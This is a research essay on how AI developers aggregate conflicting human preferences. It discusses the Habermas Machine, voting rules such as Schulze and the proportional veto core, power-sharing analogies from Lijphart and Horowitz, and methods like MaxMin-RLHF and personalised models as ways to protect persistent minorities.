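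Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage of people on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60. Across three cohorts with 1,692 participants, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement didn't change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The benefit may come from mediation in general, though, because in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

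To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement and 0.36 after the critiques. But independent raters saw no difference between the machine's and the human mediators' statements in whether they included the minority view.

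Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. If people had changed sides at random, the majority would have shrunk more often than it grew, because it had more members to lose.

In these results, the minority is whoever takes the less popular side on a single question. Each group usually discussed three questions, and Tessler and colleagues don't report whether the same people were in the minority on all three. Their published data might show this. The best place to look would be their online citizens' assembly, in which 200 people representative of the UK population discussed the same nine questions, from immigration to the minimum wage.

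### Criticism and further tests

No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with new participants, but several researchers have questioned what the ratings mean. Cohen and Kugelberg (2025), in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, suggest that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind it. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

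Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that rankings can't show whether people reasoned their way to common ground or the model just found wording that everyone could accept. The change in people's own positions is some evidence that the agreement didn't come from clever wording alone, but it doesn't show what persuaded them. Flechtner suggests comparing each pair of participants before and after the discussion. If they have reasoned together, their level of agreement about the relevant considerations should match their level of agreement about the policy.

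Others object to the goal itself, so a fairer voting rule wouldn't answer them. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Alessandro Volpe points out that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, tested how well the Habermas Machine's statements suit the least satisfied participant. Using three of the published discussions, they had a language model estimate how likely each participant would be to write the group's statement, and converted this into a perplexity score, where lower is better. For the least satisfied participant, the Habermas Machine averaged 15.7, while Blair and Larson's own method,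 which builds a statement piece by piece to suit that person, averaged 2.9. This is weak evidence against the Habermas Machine, because their method directly optimises this score, the Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model, and the score correlates only fairly weakly with people's real ratings.

There is better evidence of a problem at the drafting stage. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 language models summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on a question. The summaries were worse at representing people who thought their opinion was unusual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for an open question about how AI changes people's lives. These gaps are small, but a voting rule can't fix them because it can only choose among the drafts it receives. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge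 in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for producing diverse drafts and only avoided exact duplicates.

### Why the Schulze rule can override a minority

The Schulze rule selects any statement that more than half the group ranks first, however much everyone else dislikes it. Chooi and colleagues therefore object that the machine's good record with minorities is only an average. An average minority weight of 0.29 could come from statements that ignore the minority in half the groups and give it double weight in the other half.

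In one example, the model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. People see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult to them. The insult wins because the Schulze rule ignores how many copies of a statement there are.

In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues treat the voting rule as something designers can replace, and note that a different rule could amplify minority voices.

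### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues' alternative comes from the economist Hervé Moulin, who introduced it in 1981. A group that makes up 30 percent of the population can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. More generally, a group $T$ can block a statement if

$$\mu(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the total number of people and $S$ is the set of alternatives that every member of the group prefers to the statement. $\mu(S)$ is the probability that a statement the model writes belongs to that set. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no group can block.

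Roughly, a united 30 percent can rule out the 30 percent of statements it likes least. In the example with the insult, any minority larger than 1 percent can block it, because its members prefer the other 99 percent of drafts. The condition applies to every possible set of people, so, unlike in Polis, nobody has to sort people into groups first.

A simple procedure finds a statement in or near the core. The organiser draws a sample of statements, picks a person at random, deletes that person's least favourite, and repeats with new random picks until one statement is left. Chooi and colleagues prove that the necessary sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, but their formula still requires about 10,800 statements for 95 percent confidence of getting within 10 percentage points of the blocking threshold.

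Nobody could read thousands of statements to find the worst, so a developer who wanted this guarantee would have to use predicted preferences, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as those predictions. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may predict less accurately for people who normally write in non-standard English or another language, so some minorities could lose part of their blocking power.

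### Blocking in the two populations of ten

The ten people from the opening example show how the core changes with different divisions. Suppose each statement takes a position on all five questions, so there are 32 possible statements, and the model is equally likely to write any of them. Each person cares equally about all five questions and prefers statements that match more of their views.

In both populations, the statement that takes the majority's position on every question wins a majority vote against every other statement, so the Schulze rule selects it. With two fixed camps, the four people in the smaller camp can block a statement if they prefer more than 60 percent of the alternatives to it. They can block the Schulze rule's choice because they prefer all 31 other statements, which are 97 percent of the alternatives. They can also block any statement with four majority positions,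 because they prefer 81 percent of the alternatives, but not one with three, because they prefer only 50 percent. The larger camp can block any statement with fewer than three. The core therefore contains only statements that give the six people their position on three questions and the four people theirs on two.

If everyone takes turns losing, each person agrees with the all-majority statement on three questions and prefers only six of the 32 statements (19 percent) to it. Only a group of at least nine could block it on that basis, but no more than four people prefer any single alternative, so the statement stays in the core.

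| | Fixed camps | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze rule's choice | Majority position on all five | Majority position on all five |
| Can any group block it? | Yes | No |
| Statements in the core | 10 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Fewest wins anyone could have in the core | 2 | 1 |

The rule distinguishes the two populations without any information about camps. It gives less protection when people take turns being in the minority, because those who dislike a statement often prefer different alternatives. For example, a statement with the minority position on swearing and abortion and the majority position on everything else gives three people their preferred position on only one issue each. To block it, all three must prefer more than 70 percent of the alternatives, but only 59 percent are better for all of them.

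A developer therefore needs a second rule to choose a statement from the core. Chooi and colleagues suggest picking the one with the highest Borda score. When people take turns, this is the all-majority statement, which gives everyone three wins. With fixed camps, it is one of the statements that split the wins three to two. Such a statement lowers average satisfaction as much as random dictatorship would, but it guarantees the smaller camp its two wins.

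This works only if the statements include compromises or cover several questions at once. If the ten people considered one question at a time, with a yes statement and a no statement equally likely, the smaller camp would prefer only 50 percent of the alternatives to the majority's position. It would need to prefer more than 60 percent to block that position, so it would lose all five questions. The Habermas Machine also takes one question at a time, but its statements can express intermediate positions.

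### Simulated results

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on 100 simulated voters, which were language models playing people with different backgrounds and beliefs. Each voter wrote one statement on a political topic and ranked all 100 statements. The voting rules used data from only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements.

The researchers then checked whether any group among the full 100 could block the chosen statement. The table shows how far the best-placed group exceeded the blocking threshold, in percentage points, averaged over repeated runs. Zero means no group could block the statement.

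| Method | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Rule designed to find the core | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Borda | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| Most first choices | 8.65 | 1.58 |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 0.82 |

The Schulze rule does at least ten times worse than the rule designed for the core, but it misses by only about one percentage point on abortion, so the objection to it is mostly theoretical in these simulations. But averages can hide bad cases, and Borda's good result suggests that the voters weren't divided into two opposed camps. If they had been, Borda would have chosen the larger camp's favourite. Real people's opinions may also be distributed differently from those of simulated voters.

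On abortion, a language model asked to write the common-ground statement did about as well as the Schulze rule when the voters had mixed views. When all the voters were conservatives, the model's statements exceeded the blocking threshold by 11 to 28 points, depending on how much information it had about the voters. The rule designed for the core exceeded it by 0.13 points. A developer who lets a model write the compromise may therefore get one that suits a typical population better than the people taking part.

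### Who decides what the alternatives are

Blocking power depends on how often the model writes each kind of statement. In their simulations, Chooi and colleagues generated alternatives by having the model write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters. If a developer did this with the two fixed camps, and everyone in a camp produced the same statement, 60 percent of the alternatives would take the larger camp's side on everything and 40 percent the smaller camp's. The smaller camp needs more than 60 percent of the alternatives on its side to block anything, so it would have no effective veto. The larger camp could even block a compromise that someone else proposed. The four people in the smaller camp would lose all five questions, as they do under majority rule.

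A different set of alternatives can give a small minority a lot of influence. Suppose there are 100 questions, a camp of 10 percent disagrees with everyone else on all of them, and every combination of positions is equally likely. Most combinations split the questions roughly evenly between the two camps, so combinations that strongly favor one camp are rare. In the core, the small camp then wins 44 questions and the other 90 percent of people win only 56.

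Chooi and colleagues recognise that people would have to accept the distribution of alternatives as fair. Besides writing from random voters' viewpoints, they suggest using a model fine-tuned for the purpose or a base model, which hasn't yet been trained to act as an assistant. Someone still has to choose the method, and for a commercial assistant that would probably be the developer. Blair and Larson raise a similar concern, that consensus systems in general can give the language model control of the agenda.

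### Cohesive minorities and scattered dissenters

A blocking right is most useful where social divisions reinforce one another, because members of a fixed minority tend to prefer the same alternatives. They can use the right without organising or even knowing about each other, so it could work for annotators who never meet. Most people need it less where divisions cross-cut, since they win often enough without it.

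The power to block helps people least when they lose repeatedly for reasons that few others share. In Miller's example with seven voters and three issues, the seventh voter loses every majority vote. If all eight combinations of positions are equally likely, that voter prefers 87.5 percent of them to the one the majority votes produce, which is enough to block it because one voter in seven needs 85.7 percent. But one such voter in a hundred would need more than 99 percent and couldn't block it alone.

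Small minorities could also lose their blocking power if organisers divide a large population into small groups. In a later paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest seating 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the results in stages. A minority of 5 percent could block some statements if all 1,000 people decided together. But if its members were seated at random, about 60 of the 100 tables would have no minority members, so nobody there could block a statement on their behalf.

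## Power-sharing, and its counterparts in AI models

For much of the twentieth century, Dutch society was largely divided into separate Catholic, Protestant, socialist and liberal "pillars". A person's pillar usually predicted their school, newspaper, trade union and party. The classical claim predicts trouble for such a country, because few people have ties to more than one side. Yet Dutch democracy was stable, and the political scientist Arend Lijphart argued that this was because the leaders of the pillars shared power. If he was right, a developer may be able to compensate for divisions that reinforce one another by choosing a suitable aggregation rule.

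In 1917, for example, Dutch party leaders settled two long disputes together. The religious parties got equal state funding for their schools, and all adult men got the vote. Lijphart called this kind of system consociational democracy. His other classic cases in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) were Belgium, Austria and Switzerland. None of the four is quite like Saturn. The Dutch Catholic pillar included both employers and workers, and in Switzerland the divisions of language and religion partly cut across each other.

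Lijphart identified four devices that such countries use. Each has a rough counterpart among methods for pooling judgements about AI.

| Device | In government | Closest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Leaders of all the main groups govern together | Training for the worst-off group |
| Mutual veto | Each group can block decisions on matters vital to it | The proportional veto core |
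| Proportionality | Groups receive seats, jobs and money in line with their size | Proportional weighting |
| Segmental autonomy | Each group runs its own affairs, such as schools | Separate or personalised models |

Lijphart considered it essential that the pillars had leaders who could negotiate a bargain and persuade their followers to accept it. The counterparts in AI models lack this because annotators have no leaders.

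### Horowitz's alternative

Lijphart's devices guarantee each group a place in government after an election, however uncompromising its party was during the campaign. In *Ethnic Power Sharing*, Horowitz (2014) describes centripetalism, a rival approach of which he is the best-known advocate. It gives politicians a reason to seek votes outside their own group. Nigeria's constitution, for instance, requires a winning presidential candidate to get at least a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. The effect is similar to bridging, since a candidate can't win with votes from one region alone.

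Horowitz's main example is Malaysia. Before independence, the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes to fend off a Malay rival, so it formed an alliance with Chinese and Indian parties and compromised with them. Over time, Malay leaders redrew constituencies so that Malay votes counted for more. Non-Malay voters increasingly turned to the opposition, and the coalition's Chinese and Indian parties won only 11 seats in 2013, down from 40 in 2004. Such incentives to compromise last only as long as the majority needs the minority's votes.

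Vetoes have the opposite problem of being hard to remove. Horowitz describes Belgium and Bosnia as severely deadlocked, and Northern Ireland and Burundi as less so. Majorities usually want to change the arrangement, while minorities fear what would replace it. In Cyprus, Greek Cypriot leaders abandoned power-sharing in 1963, within three years of its introduction, with disastrous results.

### People who belong to no recognised group

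Another common criticism is that power-sharing freezes the identities it recognises and shuts out everyone else. Bosnia's 1995 peace agreement reserves the three seats of its presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, couldn't stand for the presidency, and in 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this was discrimination. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, members register as unionist, nationalist or other, and some decisions need enough support from both unionists and nationalists, but there is no equivalent requirement for members registered as "other".

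Lebanon shows how a power-sharing formula can stay in place after the population it was designed for has changed. A 1943 pact reserved the presidency for a Maronite Christian and the office of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim, and Christians held six parliamentary seats for every five held by Muslims. The ratio reflected a 1932 census, and Lebanon has not held an official census since, partly because a new count would reopen negotiations over how to share power. Civil war broke out in 1975. An AI developer that sets group weights once and never updates them risks a milder version of the same problem.

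Identities don't always become fixed, though. The Dutch pillars broke down after the Second World War as people left the churches and the middle class grew, and the Netherlands went back to ordinary majority politics. Horowitz doubts that Bosnia or Belgium will follow, because people can leave a church more easily than an ethnic group.

### Whether power-sharing preserves peace and democracy

Power-sharing is standard in peace agreements. Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, cite a count of 38 civil wars between 1945 and 1998 that ended in a negotiated settlement. All but one of the settlements included some form of power-sharing, so researchers can't learn much by comparing settlements with and without it and have to compare its types and amounts instead. Several studies have found that power-sharing helps to keep the peace, while critics argue that it does damage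 in the long run.

Lasting power-sharing is rare among countries with ethnic conflict. Horowitz counts 78 countries in Asia, Africa, Eastern Europe and other conflict-prone regions that had serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. About 20 adopted a lasting form of power-sharing in central government, nine of these arrangements survived for more than five years, and only four to six worked reasonably well. Countries that manage to agree on power-sharing may already be more cooperative than the rest, so it is hard to tell what the institutions themselves achieve.

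Graham and colleagues try to deal with this by asking whether power-sharing institutions predict the later survival of a democracy. They cover all the world's democracies from 1975 to 2015, during which 37 broke down, and combine 19 features of their institutions into three types:

- **Inclusive** power-sharing guarantees groups a place in decisions, through reserved offices, grand coalitions or vetoes.
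- **Dispersive** power-sharing divides authority between territories, as federalism does.
- **Constraining** power-sharing limits what anyone in power can do, through independent courts, civilian control of the army and protection of religious freedom.

Inclusive institutions helped democracies survive only in countries with a recent civil conflict. Dispersive institutions tended to destabilise democracies in those countries and made no systematic difference elsewhere. Constraining institutions helped in both groups of countries.

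This partly supports Lijphart's theory, since grand coalitions and vetoes seem to help where the danger is greatest. But 37 breakdowns are few to divide among three types of institution and two settings. The study also examines ethnically fractionalised countries separately, but fractionalisation doesn't measure whether divisions coincide, so we can't tell from the results whether power-sharing compensates for reinforcing divisions in particular.

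Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, found that inclusive institutions are common after conflicts but are more weakly associated with electoral democracy than dispersive or constraining ones. Such raw correlations can mislead, since the weak association may simply be because countries adopt inclusive institutions when they are already in trouble.

The result for constraining institutions is the most useful for AI developers, because courts and rights protect people without first sorting them into groups, which most of the technical methods below require.

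### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the usual single reward model with one for each group of users. The algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that best fits their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The developer needs to know which comparisons came from the same person and has to decide how many groups to look for, but doesn't need demographic labels.

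It then trains a single language model $\pi$ to achieve

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u] - \lambda\,D(\pi),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_u]$ is the average score that group $u$'s reward model gives the language model's answers, and $\lambda D(\pi)$ is the penalty for drifting from the original model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

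To show why this might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained ordinary reward models on two groups of simulated users with different preferences. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 70 percent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, the model predicted 42 percent of them, which is worse than guessing.

They then compared language models by how often GPT-4, judging on a group's behalf, preferred each model's answers to the original model's. The table shows the results for one of three pairs of groups.

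| Training method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B ten to one | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% | 60.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where its advantage for group B is 8 points. For the other two pairs, that advantage is only 2 to 3 points. With 50 test prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these results are weak evidence that the method improves on just balancing the data.

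How the developer puts the groups' scores on a common scale also matters. Comparisons determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so one group's reward model would fit the data equally well with 5 added to every score. But that group would then look well off whatever the language model did, and training would serve only the other group.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids comparing reward scores. It trains on preference comparisons labelled by group. Each group's training loss measures how badly the model fits that group's choices, and the method minimises the largest of these losses. But if one group's members answer at random, no model can get their loss below about 0.69. Reducing another group's loss below 0.69 then does not improve the objective, even if a better model could bring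 it close to zero.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests a softer version that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. This method had the best fairness scores of those tested, and its average performance was competitive. The test used multiple-choice survey questions, and the groups' preferences on these may have been fairly easy to reconcile.

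### What the minimum does to small groups

Maximising the minimum satisfaction takes no account of a group's size. Suppose two camps disagree about everything, and a person's satisfaction is measured by how often the assistant takes their side. The table shows how often each camp would get its way under three objectives.

| The developer maximises | Camps of 60 and 40 | Camps of 99 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
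| Average satisfaction | 100% and 0% | 100% and 0% |
| Average logarithm of satisfaction | 60% and 40% | 99% and 1% |
| Minimum satisfaction | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |

Maximising the minimum is much better than majority rule for the 40 people in the first population, but in the second population it gives one person as much influence as the other 99 together. The logarithm produces proportional results because it rises steeply when satisfaction is near zero and more slowly after that.

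Maximising the welfare of the worst-off person can even let one person decide every answer. Suppose 99 people value a blunt answer at 1 and a gentle answer at 0.5, while one person values them at 0 and 0.4. That person is worse off than the rest whichever answer the assistant gives, so the rule always picks the gentle answer. Average welfare is then 0.50, compared with 0.99 if the assistant were always blunt. If the developer instead measured each person's welfare as a share of the best they could get, and maximised the lowest share, the assistant would give the blunt answer a third of the time and everyone would get two-thirds of their best possible value.

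A developer can choose an objective between the average and the minimum. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses such an objective to decide whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. The objective includes a weight for each person and a number $\rho$, and lowering $\rho$ puts more emphasis on the worst off. The weights can give priority to a neglected subgroup, but in the case the paper analyses, they stop affecting the result once $\rho$ is low enough. If a developer weights groups by size and also puts strong emphasis on the worst off, the weights may therefore have no effect.

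The minimum can also miss people who lose because they belong to two groups at once. Suppose a developer choosing between two assistants tracks four groups: women, men, religious people and secular people. The population consists of 40 religious men, 40 secular women, 10 religious women and 10 secular men.

| How often each group gets its way | Assistant 1 | Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious women | 0% | 59% |
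| Everyone else | 75% | 59% |
| All women | 60% | 59% |
| All religious people | 60% | 59% |
| All men | 75% | 59% |
| All secular people | 75% | 59% |

The worst-off tracked group does slightly better with Assistant 1, so the developer would choose it, although religious women never get their way. Tracking religious women separately would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no characteristic, reaching 1,024 with ten. Grouping people by their votes, as MaxMin-RLHF does, could find the ten religious women without labels. But if the developer looked for only two groups, the algorithm might well merge these women into a larger group.

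### Proportional weighting

If opinion is almost evenly split, a few people changing their minds can switch a model trained with RLHF or Nash learning, with no drift penalty, from always giving answer A to always giving answer B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first, so that a small change in opinion has a small effect.

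Their condition, population-proportional alignment, requires

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{w(y)} \geq \alpha,$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $w(y)$ is the share of people who rank $y$ first, and $\alpha$ is above zero. Perfect proportionality means $\alpha = 1$, which random dictatorship achieves. A second condition limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. In its strictest form, a group of 10 percent can never push the probability of its favourite answer above 10 percent.

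For each pair of answers, the algorithm takes as input the share of people who prefer one to the other, with no group labels or annotator identifiers. These shares don't always reveal people's first choices. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. But A is the first choice of half the people in the first population and of nobody in the second. The algorithm therefore works out which first-choice shares are compatible with the data, then chooses a policy that fits them. The developer can also use a setting to move the policy towards the answer that beats every other in a majority vote.

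Counting only first choices can leave out a good compromise. Suppose 60 percent of people value answers A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0, while the other 40 percent value them at 0, 0.8 and 1. A perfectly proportional model would give A 60 percent of the time, C 40 percent of the time and B never. The larger group would get 0.6 on average and the smaller group 0.4, although always giving B would get everyone 0.8.

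Like random dictatorship, proportional weighting is also unnecessary when people take turns losing, because it lowers everyone's satisfaction for no gain in fairness.

### Discounting the votes of people who vote alike

Another approach gives less weight to support from closely connected people. It comes from quadratic funding, a method of paying for public projects. Each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual donations. A project with 100 donations of $1 therefore gets $10,000, most of it from a matching fund, while a project with one donation of $100 gets $100. This rewards broad support, but one person with 100 fake accounts, or 100 members of the same club, can exploit it.

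Joel Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) argue in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that quadratic funding should give more money to projects whose supporters are diverse. They point out that the standard proof that quadratic funding is optimal assumes that donors are isolated and self-interested, so even ordinary friendships undermine it. Two earlier ways of discounting connected donors failed their test of resistance to collusion. A third could take a person's donation without giving the project any more money. One of their own designs passes several versions of the test, and two others are less developed.

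A simplified version for votes would count a group of $n$ people who vote alike as $\sqrt{n}$ votes. A principle supported by a single group of 60 would get about 7.7 votes and lose to one supported by four separate groups of ten, which would get about 12.6. But if there are only two camps, of 60 and 40, the larger one always wins, by 7.7 to 6.3. The discount therefore helps only where smaller groups can combine, and does nothing for a fixed minority facing a single larger camp.

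The discount can also hurt people who agree for good reason. If 40 blind users all ask for better image descriptions, they count for about 6.3 votes, half as much as 40 people from four unrelated groups. Miller and colleagues write that "good" natural coordination and "bad" planned coordination are mathematically the same. They propose their mechanisms for funding and suggest content moderation as another use, so applying them to reward models is speculative.

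### Separate and personalised models

Lijphart's fourth device lets each group run its own affairs. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to train a separate reward model for each group instead of looking for one that suits everybody, as Gopinadh and colleagues did with their three groups of simulated raters. Separate models raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

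The algorithm's groups matched the real ones imperfectly, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Gopinadh and colleagues tested only the reward models and didn't train a language model on them. Halpern and colleagues point out that a developer with several reward models still has to decide how to use them. The developer could show users several answers, write a consensus answer, match each user to a model or pick a model at random.

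The benefit of separate models depends heavily on the structure of the divisions. With the two fixed camps of six and four, two models would raise average satisfaction from 60 to 100 percent. If the ten people take turns losing, even the best pair of models would raise it only to 70 percent, because any group of several people still contains disagreement. Group autonomy suits reinforcing divisions because the same people are on the same side from one issue to the next, which is also why the Dutch could organise so much of life by pillar.

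Where divisions cross-cut, a developer would do better to adapt the model to each individual. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes several ways to do this. For each user, the developer can store a short numerical profile, train a small add-on to the model, or include past conversations and stated preferences in the prompt. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised writing and classification, personalised models do 15 to 30 percent better than non-personalised ones.

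A steerable model lets users set the trade-offs between values themselves. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes models that take a list of weights as an extra input, so a user can ask for more caution or more helpfulness. This avoids guessing users' values from the groups they belong to.

Gârbacea acknowledges that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in the values they held when the system learned them, and make them easier to manipulate. Any of these could worsen society's divisions, even while each user gets the answers they want.

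### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Dividing a population into separate camps ignores that people belong to several groups at once. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by letting groups overlap. The developer lists the groups in advance. Each user makes one comparison, and the system needs data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and afterwards. It can then give different answers to people in different groups.

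The algorithm keeps a recommended mix of answers for each group. A user receives a weighted combination of the recommendations for all their groups, and each comparison updates all of those recommendations. The final model averages the versions from every round of training.

The guarantee uses distortion, the ratio that Gölz and colleagues apply to average welfare, but calculates it separately for each group. A group's distortion is the average welfare it would get from its own best fixed mix of answers, divided by what it actually gets. With enough comparisons, every listed group's distortion is at most

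$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ is the reliability of people's choices, as before. If $\beta$ is 5, the limit is about 2.5, so each group gets at least about 40 percent of its best possible welfare. If almost all of a group's members share the same favourite answer, and the model can give it without drifting too far from the original, the group's distortion approaches 1. Cohesive minorities therefore get the strongest protection, as they do from the proportional veto core.

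This differs from maximising the minimum because each group has its own standard. In the example with blunt and gentle answers, the developer could list the one person and the 99 others as two groups and give each the answer it prefers. Small groups require more data, however. To reach the same precision for a group that makes up 1 percent of users as for one that includes everybody, the developer needs 100 times as many comparisons in total.

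Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, placing the people in six overlapping groups based on characteristics such as age, gender and knowledge of coffee. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group, averaged over many runs. It also includes a second test, in which a language model playing different people rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue.

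| Method | Coffee | Why the sky is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise method | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, random choice served the worst-off group better than Nash learning did. Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but lowered it for several groups. The groupwise method had only a small advantage over random choice, and coffee is a much easier subject than abortion. The researchers also chose the groups partly using a reserved sample of the ratings, so a developer working with groups picked in advance might gain less.

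The guarantee also covers only each group's average, so a listed group can have a perfect score of 1 while the same 40 percent of its members lose every time. It would not cover the religious women in the earlier example unless the developer listed them as a group, and it would also miss a minority that no recorded characteristic identifies.

### When one person's answer affects others

Personalised models and the groupwise method both give different people different answers, which suits questions such as whether the model should swear. But if a landlord asks an assistant to rank applicants for a flat, the applicants have at least as much at stake as the landlord and cannot set the assistant's preferences. The same is true of anyone who receives a threatening letter that an assistant wrote to suit its user.

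Defenders of personalisation accept this. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which users can change how an assistant behaves but can't remove safety limits that apply to everyone. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should align AI with people's aspirations rather than their flaws, goes further. It calls for a non-negotiable floor to come first, and accepts that this rules out many preferences people actually have. These limits resemble Graham and colleagues' constraining institutions, since they can protect people who belong to no recognised group.

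A developer can also train a model to guarantee certain groups a minimum level of welfare. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Brenden Latham and Mehrdad Moharrami that maximises the population's average welfare while ensuring that protected groups get at least that minimum. Unlike maximising the welfare of the worst-off group, this method stops favouring a small group once it reaches the minimum. Someone has to set the minimum and decide which groups to protect.

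At present, that is usually the developer. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says that its models should serve what people value, but only under human oversight and within firm boundaries that the company sets. The leaders of the Dutch pillars negotiated the terms of their autonomy with one another. Users can adjust an assistant within its limits, but they have no comparable say over those limits.

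## When the result is legitimate for those who lose

A developer that follows the majority on every question can tell those who were outvoted that their judgements counted as much as anyone else's. Some political philosophers hold that equal votes are all fairness requires, while others argue that a persistent minority is wronged even if everybody follows the rules. The second view is more convincing for a group that loses on nearly everything, though its defenders disagree about what the wrong is. Basic rights are a separate matter because they need protection however people's opinions are divided.

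### Losing every vote under equal rules

In her 1994 talk *The Tyranny of the Majority*, Lani Guinier describes a children's magazine that showed six children choosing a game. Four wanted tag and two wanted hide-and-seek, and readers had to work out which game they would play. Guinier's four-year-old son answered that they would play both, starting with tag.

Guinier, a civil rights lawyer, had gone to court over a more serious case. In Phillips County, Arkansas, Black residents made up 53 percent of the population but only 44 percent of the electorate, and almost everyone voted along racial lines. A Black candidate could come first if several white candidates split the white vote, but without a majority had to face the runner-up in a run-off. No Black candidate had won a countywide election that century. One white candidate privately told a Black rival that the rival was the best qualified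 person running, but said he couldn't support him publicly and stay in the county.

Guinier takes from Madison the idea that majority rule is fair when the majority has to worry about losing supporters, because it then has a reason to treat the minority as it would want to be treated itself. The majority in Phillips County had no such worry. But the elections there were also unfair in other ways, such as officials moving polling places in Black neighbourhoods about eleven times in two years. The case therefore can't show by itself whether a scrupulously fair vote would wrong a persistent minority.

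Guinier's remedy was cumulative voting, in which people electing a five-member council get five votes each and can give them all to one candidate. A united 44 percent could then be sure of two seats. But Michael Lewyn explains in a review of Guinier's 1994 book that she also worried minority representatives would be outvoted once elected, and suggested giving them a veto in some circumstances. A developer that recruits a perfectly representative panel of annotators faces the same problem, because a minority on the panel can still lose every vote.

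Thomas Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, explains how democratic decisions can wrong a minority even when no one cheats. Because people disagree about justice, a society has to treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which Christiano calls public equality. Democracy does this by giving everyone an equal say, which is why people should usually obey decisions they think are mistaken. Having a say protects people from others' bias, helps them feel at home in their society and affirms that they are equals. A sizeable group that almost never gets its way loses these benefits, much as it would if it had no vote. Christiano concludes that a persistent minority undercuts the authority of democratic decisions, and recommends giving the group partial autonomy or strong rights to be consulted.

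*The Limits of Democratic Authority* (Ten, 2011) links this problem to the absence of cross-cutting interests. Without them, a persistent minority can exist even when the majority respects everyone's rights and votes sincerely for what it considers just. Christiano addresses such cases with a minimum standard for outcomes, under which a group suffers injustice if its interests fall below some threshold.

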